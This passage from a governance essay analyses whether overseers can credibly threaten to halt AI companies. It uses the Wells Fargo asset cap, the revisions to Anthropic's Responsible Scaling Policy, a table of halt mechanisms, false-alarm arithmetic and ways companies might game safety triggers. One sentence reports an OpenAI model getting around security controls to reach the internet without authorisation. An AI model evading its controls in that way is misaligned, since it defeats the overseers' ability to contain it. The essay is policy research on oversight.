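A threat to keep the cap for another year was always believable, because K was small. Branches stayed open, borrowers who needed more credit could go to other banks, and Wells Fargo remained profitable. Shareholders missed out on growth, which gave them a reason to press the managers to fix the bank's problems. The Fed did relax the cap in April 2020, when keeping it in full would have hurt people outside the bank by limiting emergency loans to small businesses.

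The cap also let Wells Fargo keep doing nearly everything it had done before. That was tolerable for a bank whose controls needed years of work, but a cap on an AI company's computing power would not remove a dangerous model the company had already trained. It would be more useful against the next model, which might need more computing power than the cap allowed.

### Promises that everyone can waive

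All these devices can fail if the parties renegotiate an arrangement after it becomes inconvenient. Suppose K is 60 and the overseer would lose 30 by relenting. To make its threat credible, the overseer deposits 40 with a charity, which will keep the money if the overseer fails to shut down a defiant company. The overseer would now lose 70 by relenting, so a shutdown looks like the better choice.

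But suppose the company defies the order anyway. The charity will get nothing if the shutdown goes ahead, so it offers to return 15 of the 40 if the overseer relents. The overseer then loses 55 by relenting, less than the 60 it would lose by acting. The charity keeps 25 and the company survives. All three prefer this deal to a shutdown, so the deposit will not deter managers who foresee it.

A promise therefore fails if everyone whose consent is needed to waive it would later prefer to do so. It can hold if at least one of them would lose from a waiver, or if they can't agree in time. In this example, the public would lose from a waiver, but its consent isn't needed.

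Anthropic's promise to pause had an even simpler weakness, because the company had made it to the public and could revise it alone. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't first put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the policy would demand for later models,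 such as security against the most capable state hackers.

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead, much of the danger would remain, as it would after a shutdown if staff moved to a rival.

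Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. They also point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

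They still think something was lost. Breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a convincing warning because it required a sacrifice from the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report admitting that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, which would cause much less alarm. But on balance they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not follow.

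Others were less forgiving. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's problem with rivals was real but foreseeable in 2023, when the company could have said more clearly that its promise depended on what they did. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

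Anthropic has since slowed down, although no promise required it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These delays are evidence that both companies can bear a short halt, but their managers chose the timing and can end the delays when they like.

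Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he proposes a law that includes industry-wide speed limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, and calls for a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. Whichever of them is right about the pace, a law would take away a company's power to waive the limits that apply to it.

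### A design for an AI company

Several published proposals include measures that could make the power more usable. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) suggests that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its research, and that other developers should be told and pause similar work. It considers making these pauses voluntary or having them required by contracts between developers, a shared auditor or the law. *Deployment Corrections* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, 2023) recommends that companies prepare to restrict or withdraw a model after release. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

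The design below combines these ideas with arrangements from other industries. Owners of American nuclear power stations, for example, must set aside money to dismantle them, and software customers sometimes have a third party hold a copy of the source code in case the supplier fails.

| Part | How it would work | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | Failing specified safety tests starts a 14-day halt to training | Raises the loss from relenting, because everyone can see that the condition has been met |
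| Outside judge | A court or expert panel decides whether to extend the halt | Gives the decision to someone who loses little by acting |
| Training before services | Existing products stay on sale unless they are dangerous themselves | Lowers K |
| Custody of weights | Moving or selling the model weights requires an outside custodian's approval | Reduces the danger that survives a shutdown |
| Funded wind-down | A separate trust holds money for customers, suppliers and secure storage | Lowers K |
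| Pay for staff who stay | Employees receive their salaries and a bonus for each month of the halt | Reduces the danger that survives, by slowing exit |

Invented figures show how the parts could work together. Suppose that, if an alarm is genuine, a company's work would cause an expected loss of 30, with 20 from a model in training and 10 from models already on sale. Halting training would cause the overseer a loss of 10, and halting services would add another 50. If half the danger would remain because people and weights could move elsewhere, halting training would prevent a loss of 10 but cause a loss of 10, so the overseer would gain nothing by acting.

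If custody of the weights and pay for staff reduce the surviving share to one fifth, halting training prevents a loss of 16 at a cost of 10, which makes the threat credible. The wind-down fund might also cut the cost of halting services from 50 to 25. But halting services would prevent a loss of only 8, so the overseer would still leave the products on sale. It would withdraw them only if the expected loss from them were more than about 31, rather than the 10 assumed here. On these figures, the design makes a threat to halt training credible much sooner than a threat of complete shutdown.

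### False alarms

If a halt does 10 units of harm and would prevent 16 if the danger is real, it is worthwhile only when the alarm is more than 62.5% likely to be right. Safety tests may not be that reliable. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 9 dangerous and 9 safe models would fail, so an alarm would be right only half the time.

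Halting training for months on that evidence would be a mistake. If a second, independent test had the same error rates, both tests would flag about 8 dangerous models and 1 safe one, so an alarm confirmed by both would be right about 90% of the time. That is a reason to use the 14 days for a second test. However, Anthropic's longer biology studies took so long that newer models had overtaken them. If the second test can't finish in time, the judge will have to decide based on the weaker evidence or extend the halt without knowing whether the alarm was right.

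### Manipulating the trigger

A company that expects a halt if it fails a test has a reason to avoid failing. It might train its model on similar questions, test an earlier version of the model, or describe an unclear result as a pass. It would help to have outside evaluators run the tests, as long as they can see the company's internal models and don't depend on it for future work. Keeping some tests secret would help too, although a fully published trigger is easier for the public and a court to check.

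Overseers can also manipulate a trigger: an official who wanted to punish a company could choose a test the company was bound to fail. Judge Lin's ruling in the Pentagon case suggests that an independent court can detect this, at least when officials have left emails that contradict their stated reasons. Detecting it would be harder if the dispute were about how to interpret a technical result.

### Exit to rivals

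Modest pay for staff would have prevented little in November 2023, when Microsoft was prepared to spend about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's employees. An AI company's researchers are worth even more to its rivals now. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so companies there can't easily stop people from leaving.

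Money would work best for a short halt, because employees who expect to return to the same project in six weeks have little reason to leave. If they expect the company to close, they have good reason to look for other jobs. Custody of the weights might then matter more than pay, because former employees would have to train a new model elsewhere. Custody would not stop a rival that was about to finish a similar model. Alaga and Schuett's proposal that other developers pause too addresses this problem directly, though competition law might forbid developers from agreeing to it privately.

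The fund would have to be very large as well. If all its business stopped for six months, Anthropic would owe about $35 billion on its computing contracts alone. A halt only to training would require a much smaller fund, because the company could keep earning money from customers. The trust would also have to keep its money separate from the company's, or the company's creditors might claim it in a bankruptcy.

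### Delay in court

In an ordinary lawsuit the company can keep training while the overseer waits for a judgment, so delay helps the company. Under this design, training stops for 14 days, so delay during that time hurts the company. Judge Lin needed 17 days to issue a temporary order against the Pentagon's measures, so even an urgent case might not finish in time. If the halt ended automatically on the fifteenth day, the company could win by prolonging the hearing. If the halt continued until the judge ruled, the overseer could do serious harm with a weak case. A single extension of a few weeks, with a fixed date for the decision, would limit both tactics.

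The company would probably also try to renegotiate. It might offer stricter future testing in return for permission to resume, which would tempt an overseer with a high K. A contract that required other developers' consent would make this harder, because they would not want a competitor to resume early. But if the same rule was holding them all back, they would probably agree to waive it together. The halt would then last only if the law required it and the government was willing to enforce it.
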